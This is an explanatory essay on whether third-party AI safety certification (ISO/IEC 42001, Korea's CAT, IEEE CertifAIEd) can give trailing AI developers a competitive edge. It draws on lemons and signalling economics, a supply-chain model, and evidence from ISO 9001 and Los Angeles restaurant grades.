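# Whether AI safety certification can act as a competitive advantage for developers

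## What is being certified, and what would count as an advantage?

In AI safety certification, a body other than the developer examines an AI product, or the organisation behind it, and states in writing that it meets a published standard. Certification is part of the wider assurance industry, which tests, audits and certifies AI systems for the people who rely on them.

A few frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell the most capable AI models, and most other developers trail them. Some officials, companies and researchers argue that a trailing developer can still win customers, particularly cautious ones such as banks, hospitals and public agencies, by proving that its models are safe. In South Korea, people openly make this argument for the country's own developers. Critics reply that safety testing and paperwork cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one, so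 safety requirements burden small firms most. The dispute is hard to settle for "certification" in general because schemes with similar names assess quite different things.

### Who examines what

| Kind of evidence | Who issues it | What they examine | How long it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own safety test | The developer | A model, usually before release | No fixed term; it describes the version tested |
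| Government evaluation | A state institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute | A model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards | No fixed term; it describes the version tested |
| Outside audit | An auditing or testing firm | Whatever the contract covers | The date or period that the report covers |
| Management-system certificate, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | An organisation's procedures for managing AI risk | Three years, with an audit every year |
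| Product certificate, such as South Korea's CAT or IEEE CertifAIEd | The scheme's owner, sometimes through outside assessors | A named model or system | Varies; a new version may need a new certificate |

Developers publish their own test results in documents called model cards or system cards. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) classes a company's assessment of its own products as first-party assurance. The obvious weakness of this assurance is that no outsider has checked the results. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) adds the less obvious problem that a company that documents its model's flaws gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a list of them, while a company that keeps quiet avoids that exposure.

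Government evaluators have no commercial interest in the result, but they do not issue certificates. In November 2024 the UK and US AI Safety Institutes published a joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested the model's capabilities in biology, cyber operations and software development, and the effectiveness of its safeguards. They reported their findings without setting a pass mark, so Anthropic could cite the results but had no label to put on the product.

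The value of an outside audit to a buyer depends on what it covers. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* offers customers a SOC 2 Type 2 report, a common kind of audit report on how a service company protects data. The latest one covers OpenAI's controls for security, availability, confidentiality and privacy from July 2025 to June 2026. A customer can learn from it how OpenAI handles uploaded files, but not whether the model gives dangerous advice.

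The word "independent" also needs care. Groves and colleagues reserve "third-party" for reviewers who have no contract with the company under review and use "second-party" for auditors the company hires, though they accept that the line is not always clear in practice. By that definition, much certification is second-party, because the applicant pays the certifier. This payment can affect even the dates on a certificate. European Accreditation's *Question 51.7 Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) concerns certifiers that had been issuing one-year certificates to make sure clients paid for the next audit. European Accreditation answered that a certificate must show the full cycle, normally three years.

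### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, the procedures by which an organisation governs the AI it builds or uses. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. According to the think tank CEPA, it requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. ISO intends the standard for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI, so a hospital that buys a model can hold the same certificate as the company that trained it.

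Certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers' competence and impartiality. When Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025, it named its certifier as Schellman Compliance, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States. The equivalent British body, UKAS, accredited its first certifier for the standard only in November 2025, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements for certifiers to the general ones for auditing management systems, in July 2025, after several of the large AI companies already had their certificates.

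Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is an example of this cycle. In November 2024 it announced a certificate covering four services, Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* reports that it passed that audit a year later with no findings. A company can choose how much of its business to certify. AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the certified "organisation" can be a single department of a larger one. It adds that a new company may qualify before it is fully operational if it can show suitable procedures and policies. In principle, this means a firm could be certified before it has any customers.

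The auditor checks that the company has a working method for finding and treating risks, but does not test how a model responds to a malicious user. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page, which lists Google Cloud, Workspace and the Gemini app as certified, notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". CEPA points out that the certificate does not guarantee that nobody can misuse Claude, or that Gemini is free from bias. Certifiers can state such limits more plainly than their clients' press releases do. EY CertifyPoint (2026), which certified Google to the older quality-management standard ISO 9001, states on the certificate that it expresses no assurance about the organisation's performance and does not authorise the labelling of products.

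A buyer still learns from certification that someone at the company is responsible for AI risk and that the company has a process for handling incidents. An outsider has confirmed both, which is more than a buyer can get from a sales presentation.

### A company, a model or a finished service

Announcements often fail to distinguish between these objects. IBM's certification covers the management system behind its Granite language models, but the headline of Gauthier and Leist's announcement, *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, suggests that the models themselves were certified.

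In South Korea, the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards body, runs a private programme called Certification of AI Trustworthiness (CAT), which certifies individual models. In July 2026 the telecoms company KT announced that its language model Mideum K 2.5 Pro had passed version 2.0 of the scheme (Yun, 2026, *KTCorporation Obtains Reliability Certification for Super-Large AI 'Mideum K 2.5 Pro'*). The model has 32 billion parameters, and KT sells it to businesses for tasks such as customer service and office automation. KT already had a CAT certificate for an earlier model in the series, Mideum K 2.0 Base, and obtained a separate one for the new model. This is a drawback of certifying models, because a developer that releases several a year needs a new certificate for each, whereas a certificate for procedures carries over from one release to the next.

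In May 2026, however, TTA awarded a CAT certificate to the provincial government of Gyeonggi for how it governs its use of AI, rather than for a model. According to DigitalToday, TTA assessed five areas: decision-making, data use, organisational culture and values, regulatory compliance, and risk management. KT's certificate has the same name, so a buyer cannot tell from the name alone whether anyone tested a model.

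The IEEE, an international association of engineers, offers another product certificate, IEEE CertifAIEd. The applicant picks an authorised assessor, who examines an AI system under four headings: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE's *From Compliance to Competitive Advantage* tells holders to recertify regularly but sets no interval. The programme is open to applicants and, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, certifies the system itself. But its headings come from AI ethics and do not include resistance to deliberate misuse, a central concern in safety evaluations of large language models.

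Product certificates and management-system certificates cover different things that buyers cannot easily check for themselves. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes credence attributes, which outsiders can detect only through many observations, from Potemkin attributes, which they cannot detect at all. Whether a system treats different groups of users fairly or withstands rare attacks is a credence attribute, while how thoroughly the developer tested it before release is a Potemkin attribute. A product certificate can cover credence attributes because an assessor can run tests that no single customer would run. A management-system certificate mostly covers Potemkin attributes, because an auditor can look inside the company.

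Even a good certificate for a model doesn't cover the larger service in which customers mostly use it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that tests of a model alone cannot capture real-world results, which depend on who uses a system, for what purpose, with what access and under whose oversight. Suppose a bank builds an assistant for its customers on KT's model. KT's certificate does not cover the instructions the bank writes, the assistant's access to account records or the bank's decisions about when staff should step in. A developer that sells a finished service can in principle certify most of what the buyer will use, while one that sells only the model leaves part of the work and risk with the buyer.

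### Measuring an advantage

The idea that certificates help sellers is not peculiar to AI. In 2023 a British government unit, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, asked experts in fields such as aerospace, cybersecurity and medical devices how certification had developed there. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports two main drivers. In some sectors regulation imposes requirements, and firms need certificates to show that they comply. In others firms volunteer, because a certificate sets them apart from competitors. A firm may profit either way, but the gains look different, and there are four places to look for them:

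- **Win rate in tenders:** the share of its bids that the firm wins, with and without the certificate.
- **Price premium:** how much more buyers pay for the certified product than for a comparable uncertified one.
- **Market access:** the value of contracts that only certified sellers can compete for.
- **Finance and insurance:** any reduction in the firm's borrowing costs or insurance premiums.

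Market access depends on the law as much as on the certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 is now a European standard as well as an international one, but EVS's *ISO/IEC 42001*, from Estonia's standards body, says that it does not replace laws or regulations. The European Union's AI Act relies on its own standards. The first of these, on quality management for providers of high-risk AI, was published in July 2026. CEPA explains that companies following it will be presumed compliant once the European Commission formally recognises it. A company that has only ISO/IEC 42001 gets no such presumption.

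A rise in any of the four measures is not yet a competitive advantage. The certified firm must do better than it would have done uncertified, and it must also do better relative to its rivals. Write *s*(*a*, *b*) for the share of contracts that a firm wins, where *a* is 1 if the firm has the certificate and 0 if not, and *b* is 1 or 0 in the same way for its rivals. The certificate gives an advantage if

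*s*(1, *b*) > *s*(0, *b*) and *s*(1, *b*) > *s*(0, 0).

The first inequality compares the firm's position with and without certification, taking its rivals as they are. The second compares the firm's position with the one it had when nobody was certified.

A hypothetical example shows why both inequalities are necessary. Suppose a firm wins 10 contracts in 100 when no firm is certified, and 18 when it alone is certified. Both inequalities hold, and the firm has an advantage. Then its rivals certify too, and it falls back to 10. It would win only 4 if it gave up the certificate, so the first inequality still holds and the firm has reason to keep paying the auditor. But its share is no larger than before anyone certified, and it now has the auditor's fees to pay. A certificate that every rival also holds is a condition of entry. Buyers can use it to exclude sellers who lack it, but if it is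 pass-or-fail, they can't use it to choose among those who have it.

Something like this has happened with ISO/IEC 42001, at least among the biggest sellers. Samsung SDS obtained the certificate in August 2024 for AI services including its FabriX platform, and KED Global's *Samsung SDS gains AI management system certification* describes it as the first company in Korea's IT-services industry to do so. AWS followed in November, Manfra (2024) announced Google Cloud's certificate in December, and Anthropic's came in January 2025. Samsung SDS was therefore certified three to five months before these much larger companies. CEPA also lists Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI as holders, but OpenAI's status is less certain. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists certificates for information security and privacy but not ISO/IEC 42001.

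The result of the test depends on who the rivals are. The certificate gives a small Korean developer no advantage over Anthropic, but it may well give it an advantage over another small Korean developer that has none. An advantage over domestic competitors is worth having, but the claim that certification provides one is much weaker than the claim that trailing developers can use safety to take business from frontier developers.

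Evidence that would satisfy the test is harder to find than claims that certification helps firms commercially. IEEE promises holders of its certificate faster sales, customers who are more willing to buy, and lower insurance premiums. These benefits are close to the measures listed above, but IEEE gives no win rates, prices or premiums to support them. The one case it names is the City of Vienna, a public authority rather than a company competing for customers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who want more certification, say the market does not currently reward firms for investing in responsible AI.

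Sales figures could also mislead. KT announced its CAT certificate together with strong results on capability benchmarks, including a task-completion rate of about 87% in a test of how well models operate real systems. If KT's sales to businesses rise, the certificate may have contributed little. Comparing certified firms with uncertified ones has a similar problem, because the two groups already differ. Cihon and colleagues cite research on older schemes in which firms with higher revenues tended to implement the certified practices more fully because they had the resources. Such firms would probably have outsold their rivals even without certification.

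## Why might a developer with a weaker model compete on certified safety?

With so little sales evidence, advocates of certification rely mostly on economic theory. Applied to a trailing developer, their argument has four premises:

1. Buyers cannot observe how safe a model is. A demonstration will not reveal a rare failure, and months of use may not either.
2. Some buyers fear a loss from a serious incident that would outweigh anything they could gain from a slightly better model.
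3. A credible certificate lowers the risk that these buyers expect.
4. A trailing developer can earn a certificate sooner than it can close the gap in capability.

According to this argument, cautious buyers will choose a certified weaker model over an uncertified stronger one. The main difficulty is that the argument doesn't cover what happens once the stronger model is certified too.

### Who makes the argument

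Outside South Korea, most people who call safety a competitive advantage mean an advantage for a country or a whole industry, not for a company with a weaker model.

The most developed American version of this argument is *Assuring Intelligence*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations essay by Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. Nguyen expects the market to split. Independently validated systems would sell at higher prices in health care, finance, critical infrastructure, national security and government, while unvalidated ones would compete on price everywhere else. Procurement rules, insurers' underwriting standards and company directors' fear of liability would create the premium.

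Nguyen's main precedent is aviation. American airlines opposed reporting requirements, but public crash investigations and protected reporting of near misses gave the United States a safety record that helped its standards spread abroad. A more recent example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that manages people's email and calendars. It spread quickly in January 2026, and within days researchers found more than 230 malicious packages in its official registry of add-ons. Businesses have since banned it, which Nguyen takes as a sign that a lack of assurance limits a system's adoption. The bans show that companies avoid a product with known security holes, but not that they would pay extra for a certified one, and Nguyen gives no prices or sales figures.

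The essay urges the United States, home of the frontier developers, to build this advantage, but Nguyen also makes a point that better suits trailing developers: the nation that shapes AI governance "need not possess the most advanced models" and needs only the trust of others. A trailing developer may not earn that trust abroad with a certificate from its own government. The Chinese government, for example, approves generative AI models before release, which gives developers a clear path to market at home, but buyers in Europe and allied countries do not accept the approval as proof of safety.

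In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect developers that pass rigorous audits to gain an advantage in procurement, particularly with governments and regulated industries. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate, audit or insure AI. Brundage and colleagues also warn that because audits will always cost something, responsible developers could end up at a disadvantage if only some take part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

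European advocates come closer to treating Europe's lag in AI as a reason to compete on trust. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, wants Europe to make reliability and trustworthiness its defining strengths in a global race driven by speed and scale, according to *Apply AI Strategy*, its report on its January 2026 plenary. *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act Market Analysis*, from the German AI research centre DFKI, calls for "a clear, deliberate message" that trust offers competitive advantage, but the first priority it lists is raising more capital for European AI companies.

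Some of the European advocates have a commercial interest in promoting trust. Ducouret and Iranfar (2025) wrote for the World Economic Forum that investors, governments and procurement teams now reward companies that can demonstrate certification. Iranfar works for CertX, a certifier. Klee (2026), head of the German company Brighter AI, made a similar case in *Trust is a competitive advantage*, but about data protection rather than model safety.

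The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was more guarded. According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace*, its July 2025 report suggested that reputation and customer trust may give companies a "competitive advantage" reason to adopt assurance voluntarily. The practitioners the institute interviewed thought this was not enough without regulation and, in particular, legal liability for harm. Nguyen has moved in the same direction, arguing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* in September 2026 that voluntary commitments by AI companies are a start, but that real safety would require enforceable standards and independent oversight.

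### A market for lemons

The economics behind the first premise comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which uses the used-car market to show how hidden quality can stop trade altogether. A "lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Suppose car quality, *x*, is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and an owner values a car at *x* while a potential buyer values it at 1.5*x*. If everyone could see the quality, buyer and owner could agree on a price for any car.

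Now suppose only the owner knows the quality. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at 1 or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, so buyers will pay at most 0.75. At that price, owners who value their cars at more than 0.75 won't sell either. The average falls to 0.375, for which buyers will pay about 0.56. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

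A developer that spends heavily on safety is like the seller of a good used car, which buyers can't easily tell from a bad one. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI markets are prone to this problem because less cautious developers can make similar safety claims while spending less.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested the idea on 330 people recruited online. Each participant made 30 decisions about loan applications, skin images that might show cancer, and hotel reviews that might be fake, either deciding for themselves or delegating to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right about 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, about 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some groups knew nothing about the individual systems. Others saw an accuracy score for each, but a third of the lemons scored as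 well as the good systems.

The market in this experiment did not collapse. Without information about the AI systems, participants used AI too little when lemons (bad systems) were rare and too much when they were common. The scores did not change how often people delegated to AI, but they led people to choose better systems, and the improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. A safety label might therefore win a certified developer customers from other AI suppliers without persuading anyone new to use AI. The researchers also held the price fixed, so the experiment cannot show whether buyers would pay more for a labelled product.

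The experiment also shows that the value of a label depends on how many bad products carry it. When six of the ten systems were lemons, four good systems and two lemons scored high, so a participant who picked a high scorer at random had a two-thirds chance of getting a good system. When nine were lemons, one good system and three lemons scored high, and the chance fell to a quarter.

People were reluctant to delegate decisions even when they had complete information. One group of 30 could choose between nine lemons and one good system, and could always tell which was the good one. They mostly avoided the lemons but delegated only about 58% of their decisions to the good system, which was right 90% of the time. A certificate can remove doubt about which product is good, but some buyers hold back for other reasons, such as a general dislike of risk.

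Certification is one of several remedies for hidden quality. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licences. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying the brand. Both probably favour frontier developers, which have more money to honour a guarantee and better-known names to lose. A trailing developer therefore has more need of certification by a third party.

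### Why a certificate must be hard for unsafe firms to get

If proof of quality were free and reliable, economists would expect almost every seller to provide it. The best seller would disclose first. Buyers would then think less of the silent ones, so the next best would disclose, and so on until only the worst stayed silent. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews why this process, known as unravelling, often does not happen. Erlei and colleagues mention some of the reasons, including sellers who publish favourable results, withhold bad ones or make their products hard to compare. Some developers may also not know how safe their own models are, so a developer that does know of a problem can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

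If buyers start to treat the lack of a certificate as a bad sign, the leader has a strong reason to get one. This unravelling would help buyers but threaten a trailing developer's strategy.

A certificate must also be unprofitable for unsafe firms to obtain, or buyers can learn nothing from it. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) works this out for education. In its example, employers cannot tell workers who produce 1 from workers who produce 2, so they pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 1/2.

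The less productive group skips the education if 2 − *y*\* < 1, so *y*\* must exceed 1. The more productive group gets it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, so *y*\* must be below 2. Any *y*\* between 1 and 2 separates the two groups, even though nobody learns anything from the education in this model.

For certification, let *G* be the extra profit that a certificate brings. It is an informative signal if

cost to a safe firm < *G* < cost to an unsafe firm.

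"Cost" here covers everything the firm must do to pass, including retraining the model, repeating failed tests and delaying a launch. Suppose *G* is $5 million, and passing would cost a safe firm $2 million and an unsafe one $8 million. Then only the safe firm applies. But if the unsafe firm can pass for $3 million by training its model on the test questions, both apply, and buyers can't use certification to tell them apart.

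A management-system certificate is a poor signal of how a model behaves. An auditor who checks procedures may charge much the same whether or not the model is safe, and a company with an unsafe model can still keep good records. For the certificate to signal safety, it must also cost some developers less because their models are safer. If it costs them less because they are larger, as critics of safety requirements suspect, the certificate separates large firms from small ones.

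Signalling can even leave good sellers worse off. Suppose that only 10% of Spence's workers are less productive. Without a signal, employers pay everyone the average, 1.9. If the more productive workers get just enough education to distinguish themselves, they earn 2 but spend just over 0.5 on education, which leaves them with less than 1.5. They cannot avoid this by skipping the education, because employers would then assume they were less productive. Similarly, if buyers already believe that most AI suppliers are safe, a certification scheme could cost safe developers more than it brings them.

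A certificate may be worth most to a firm that buyers do not yet trust. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) includes a model of an online market in which a good seller can either grade its own product for free or pay an outsider to do it. Let *V* be what buyers will pay for a product they know is good, *p* the probability they assign to a self-graded product being good, and *c* the cost of the outside grade. The seller earns *V* − *c* with the outside grade and *pV* without it, so paying makes sense if *c* < (1 − *p*)*V*. If *V* is 100 and buyers are 90% sure of a famous company's own test results, an outside grade is worth at most 10 to that company. If buyers are only 40% sure of an unknown company's results, the grade is worth up to 60.

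In that model, bad sellers can never obtain the outside grade. Real certifiers are less reliable, and buyers may not believe them even when they are right. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level.

The certifiers' independence is also in dispute. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that some outside evaluators had been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Nguyen notes that evaluators get most of their money from a small group of like-minded philanthropists and from the companies they evaluate. In *Market Development* (2024), the NTIA, a US government agency, supported certification as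 a way to build a market for trustworthy AI, but named legitimacy and credibility as a major challenge.

### When would a buyer choose the weaker model?

Even a fully credible certificate may not make up for a gap in capability. A simple, purely illustrative calculation shows how much it can do. Let a buyer's surplus from a model be

surplus = value − price − (probability of an incident × loss from an incident).

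The leader's model is worth 100 to the buyer and the trailing developer's is worth 80. Both cost 40, and the buyer believes each carries a 5% risk of a serious incident. Without certificates, the buyer always prefers the leader's model by 20.

Now the trailing developer obtains a certificate, and the buyer's estimate of its risk falls to 1%. With *L* for the loss, the buyer chooses the trailing model if

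80 − 40 − 0.01*L* > 100 − 40 − 0.05*L*,

which simplifies to *L* > 500. In general, at equal prices, the loss must exceed the gap in value divided by the gap in perceived risk, here 20 divided by 0.04. The table gives the buyer's surplus at several sizes of loss. The last column supposes that the leader gets the certificate too and its perceived risk also falls to 1%.

| Loss from an incident | Leader, uncertified | Trailing model, certified | Leader, certified |
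|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 39 | 59 |
| 500 | 35 | 35 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 2,000 | −40 | 20 | 40 |
| 5,000 | −190 | −10 | 10 |

As long as the leader has no certificate, a trailing developer that gets certified can win two kinds of customer. Buyers with a loss between 500 and 1,200 would otherwise have bought from the leader, while those with a loss between 1,200 and 4,000 would have bought nothing, because the uncertified models cost more than they are worth to them. Nguyen and other advocates often have these hesitant buyers in mind, but in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, better information moved people between systems without increasing their use of AI. If real buyers behave the same way, most of the gain has to come from the leader's existing customers.

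If one unit is $1,000 a year, the stronger model is worth $100,000 a year to the buyer and the weaker one $80,000. The certificate changes the buyer's choice once an incident would cost more than $500,000. A bank that lets an AI system handle payments could easily lose that much, while a marketing team that uses one to draft slogans probably could not. The same company can have both kinds of task, so a developer with a weaker model may do better to look for high-risk tasks than for cautious customers in general.

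The loss also has to fall on the buyer. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that many of the harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens companies' reasons to prevent them. A bank that buys a customer-service assistant may care a great deal about wrong advice on mortgages but very little about whether the model could help someone write malware. A certificate for resistance to misuse might benefit the public but do almost nothing to attract buyers like this. Liability law can change this by making the buyer pay for harm to others, which fits what practitioners told the Ada Lovelace Institute. Insurance reduces the buyer's own loss, and so weakens the reason to choose a certified product, unless the insurer charges less for certified products.

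The example is quite sensitive to its numbers:

- **A weak certificate wins nobody.** If it lowers the perceived risk only to 4%, the trailing model beats the leader when the loss exceeds 2,000. By then neither is worth buying. To win any customers at all, the certificate has to bring the perceived risk below about 3.3%.
- **The weaker model still has to be good.** With a perceived risk of 1%, it wins some customers only if it is worth more than 52. Below that, any buyer who finds it worth its price prefers the leader.
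- **A trusted brand protects the leader.** If buyers already put the leader's risk at 3%, the threshold doubles from 500 to 1,000.
- **The cost of certification matters.** Every unit that the trailing developer adds to its price to pay for the certificate raises the threshold by 25.

The outcome changes much more when the leader also certifies. The two models then carry the same perceived risk, so the loss cancels out and the buyer prefers the leader by 20 whatever the stakes. To win, the trailing developer would have to cut its price from 40 to below 20, which would have worked just as well if neither model were certified.

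The low cost of testing supports the fourth premise and makes this outcome more likely. In *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, Wilson (2024) estimated that a high-quality set of pre-release tests would cost about $235,000, compared with $191 million to train Google's Gemini. If those figures are roughly right, a trailing developer can afford the tests long before it can afford to match Gemini. But Google can afford them too, so the trailing developer needs to certify first, and the time it would take to catch up in capability does not help it do so.

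Leading developers are already moving toward certification. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a plan with the White House in September 2026 that focuses on independent audits and internal controls. Although an audit is not yet a certificate, a company that has prepared for an audit has done much of the work needed to get certified.

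A trailing developer could still gain from being certified first. Nguyen argues that procurement decisions over the next three years will create dependencies that last a generation. If changing suppliers costs a customer 25 in the example, a customer who chose the trailing model while it alone had a certificate would stay after the leader was certified too, because the better model is worth only 20 more. But the switching cost also protects the leader's existing customers. A buyer who already uses the leader's model would have to gain at least 25 from switching, which raises the threshold for winning that buyer from 500 to 1,125.

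The advantage could also last if certificates reported how safe a model is, not just whether it passed, and the weaker model were measurably safer. If certification lowered perceived risk to 3% for the leading model and 1% for the weaker one, buyers with a loss above 1,000 would still prefer the weaker model.

### Who pays for safety in a supply chain?

The buyer in this example uses the model directly, but many real buyers are companies that build a product on someone else's model and sell it to their own customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) studies how much each side would spend on safety in this arrangement. It models one provider that supplies a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that run chatbots. Tsoy assumes that the agency, not the provider, bears the cost if a chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice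 about cancelling a booking.

The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. It then bargains with each company over the fee for access. Each company can add safety training of its own, and finally they compete for customers. A company's cost per unit of output is

*a* + *b*/*N*^β,

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* reflects how expensive its errors are, *N* is the total amount of effective safety training, and β sets how fast errors fall as *N* grows. The total is *N* = *k* + *n*^ρ. Here *k* is the company's own training data, *n* is the provider's, and ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general data carries over to the company's particular task.

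Each company has a target for *N* and adds whatever the provider has not supplied. If the provider does more, the companies do less, but the total never falls. Competition raises the companies' targets above the level that would maximise the whole industry's profit, because part of what a company gains from a safer product is business taken from its rivals. In Tsoy's formulas, a company's incentive to invest is a third stronger than the industry's when two companies sell fairly similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and 2.3 times as strong when five do. But more competition also lowers profits, so it can reduce total spending on safety.

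The provider has the opposite problem, because its training makes the model safer for every company, but it pays the whole cost and recovers only part of the benefit through fees. If companies pay by subscription, bargaining gives the provider half of the gain, ρ is 0.5 and the companies still do some training of their own, then under Tsoy's formulas the provider collects only about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise joint profits. The companies would be better off if they jointly paid for more, but they don't do so when each bargains over fees separately. The provider invests even less when it charges by the token, which is common for AI models, than when it charges a subscription.

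Tsoy says only that the provider "may" underinvest, because rivalry between companies encourages it to invest more. The companies value safety more than the industry as a whole does, so they will pay more for it.

Tsoy does not model certificates or competition between a leader and a trailing provider, but two points still apply. First, the companies in Tsoy's model already know how safe the provider's AI is, and the provider still invests too little in safety. A certificate could help a provider charge for safety by informing customers, but it would not give the provider the whole benefit. Second, the provider's return grows with the number of companies it serves, so a trailing developer with few customers has less reason to invest in safety than a leader with many, unless it expects the investment to bring in new ones. The trailing developer might do better to sell finished services, since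 it would then keep more of the benefit.

Regulation can make up part of the shortfall. Tsoy considers a minimum level of safety for the finished products and, separately, an audit that sets a minimum for the provider's model. A minimum for finished products raises total safety only if it is above what companies already choose. If an audit makes the provider do more training, companies that were adding their own training cut it by an equivalent amount, so total safety rises only once the provider's training alone exceeds the companies' target. Subsidies and higher fines for accidents also increase investment, though subsidies cost public money. If the rules are too strict, companies may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market, which is a serious risk for a trailing developer with thin profits.

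In an earlier model, from *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a weak safety requirement can instead leave the technology less safe than no requirement would. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of competition and bargaining between companies. But Tsoy's more favourable result covers only everyday errors, such as toxic or unqualified answers, not catastrophic risks, and assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. If an unsafe provider could pass the audit cheaply, the minimum standard would not constrain the firms it was meant for.

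## What have certificates done for sellers in other markets?

AI certificates are too new to have much of a sales record, but economists have studied what older ones did for the firms that held them. Their main difficulty is self-selection: better firms may be more likely to get certified, so a simple comparison mixes two things:

observed gap = gain caused by the certificate + gap that would exist anyway.

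Suppose certified firms grow by 8% a year and uncertified ones by 3%. If the certified firms would have grown by 6% anyway, the certificate caused only 2 points of the 5-point gap. Researchers can't observe that 6%, so they have to estimate it, and some have found much better ways than others.

### ISO 9001 and company growth

The older standard most similar to ISO/IEC 42001 is ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management. Both cover procedures rather than products, and certification is voluntary.

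Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards, and the survivors' sales, employment and payrolls grew faster than those of comparable firms. Matching removes the differences that researchers can see in the records, but the records may omit some important ones. For example, a firm that plans to expand has more reason to get certified than a similar firm that doesn't, and it would probably have grown faster even without the certificate.

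*Attribution Testing* (Dick, Heras and Casadesús, 2006) reviewed 30 studies of ISO 9000, the family of standards that includes ISO 9001. Many reported benefits, but 27 showed only a correlation between certification and good performance. The other three followed firms before and after certification. In two of them, Häversjö's study of 800 Danish companies and Wayhan, Kirche and Khumawala's study of 96 American organisations, the certified ones were already more profitable beforehand and made no significant gains afterwards. In the third, Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch studied 544 American firms and also found that certified firms started ahead. They then matched each certified firm with one that had performed similarly before certification, and found small gains in sales and return on assets that became significant as they added up.

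ISO 9001 probably helps the companies that adopt it, but by less than a comparison of certified and uncertified firms would suggest. Both studies that matched firms carefully found gains. Of the two studies that found no gains, one had only 48 certified organisations, too few to detect a small effect.

Certificates help sellers partly by giving them access to markets. In a study of 1,000 firms in Australia and New Zealand, the main reason firms gave for certifying was to gain or keep customers who would not buy from them without a certificate. The study found no significant benefit to performance. By 2004 more than half a million organisations in 149 countries held a certificate. Dick and colleagues also cite evidence that firms gain less when they certify only because of outside pressure than when they want to improve their own processes, though not every study agrees. If this holds for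 AI, a developer that seeks a certificate only to win tenders may get little else from it.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades avoid much of the self-selection problem because the county graded every restaurant. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their inspection results, and in January 1998 inspectors began giving each one a card for its window: A for 90 or more out of 100, B for the 80s and C for the 70s. The county had inspected restaurants for years, but the cards made the results easier for customers to see.

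Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), used tax records to follow the quarterly revenue of 13,544 restaurants. Most inspections came at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their first card served as a comparison group. They also compared each restaurant with itself over time, so that its general popularity wouldn't distort the result.

Before the county issued grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Where display was compulsory, the cards raised revenue by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and 0.7% at B-grade restaurants, and lowered it by 1% at C-grade restaurants. Average revenue was about $260,000 a year, so the increase for an A was nearly $15,000. An A therefore met both conditions for a competitive advantage, because a restaurant earned more with an A than with a B, and more than it had before the cards.

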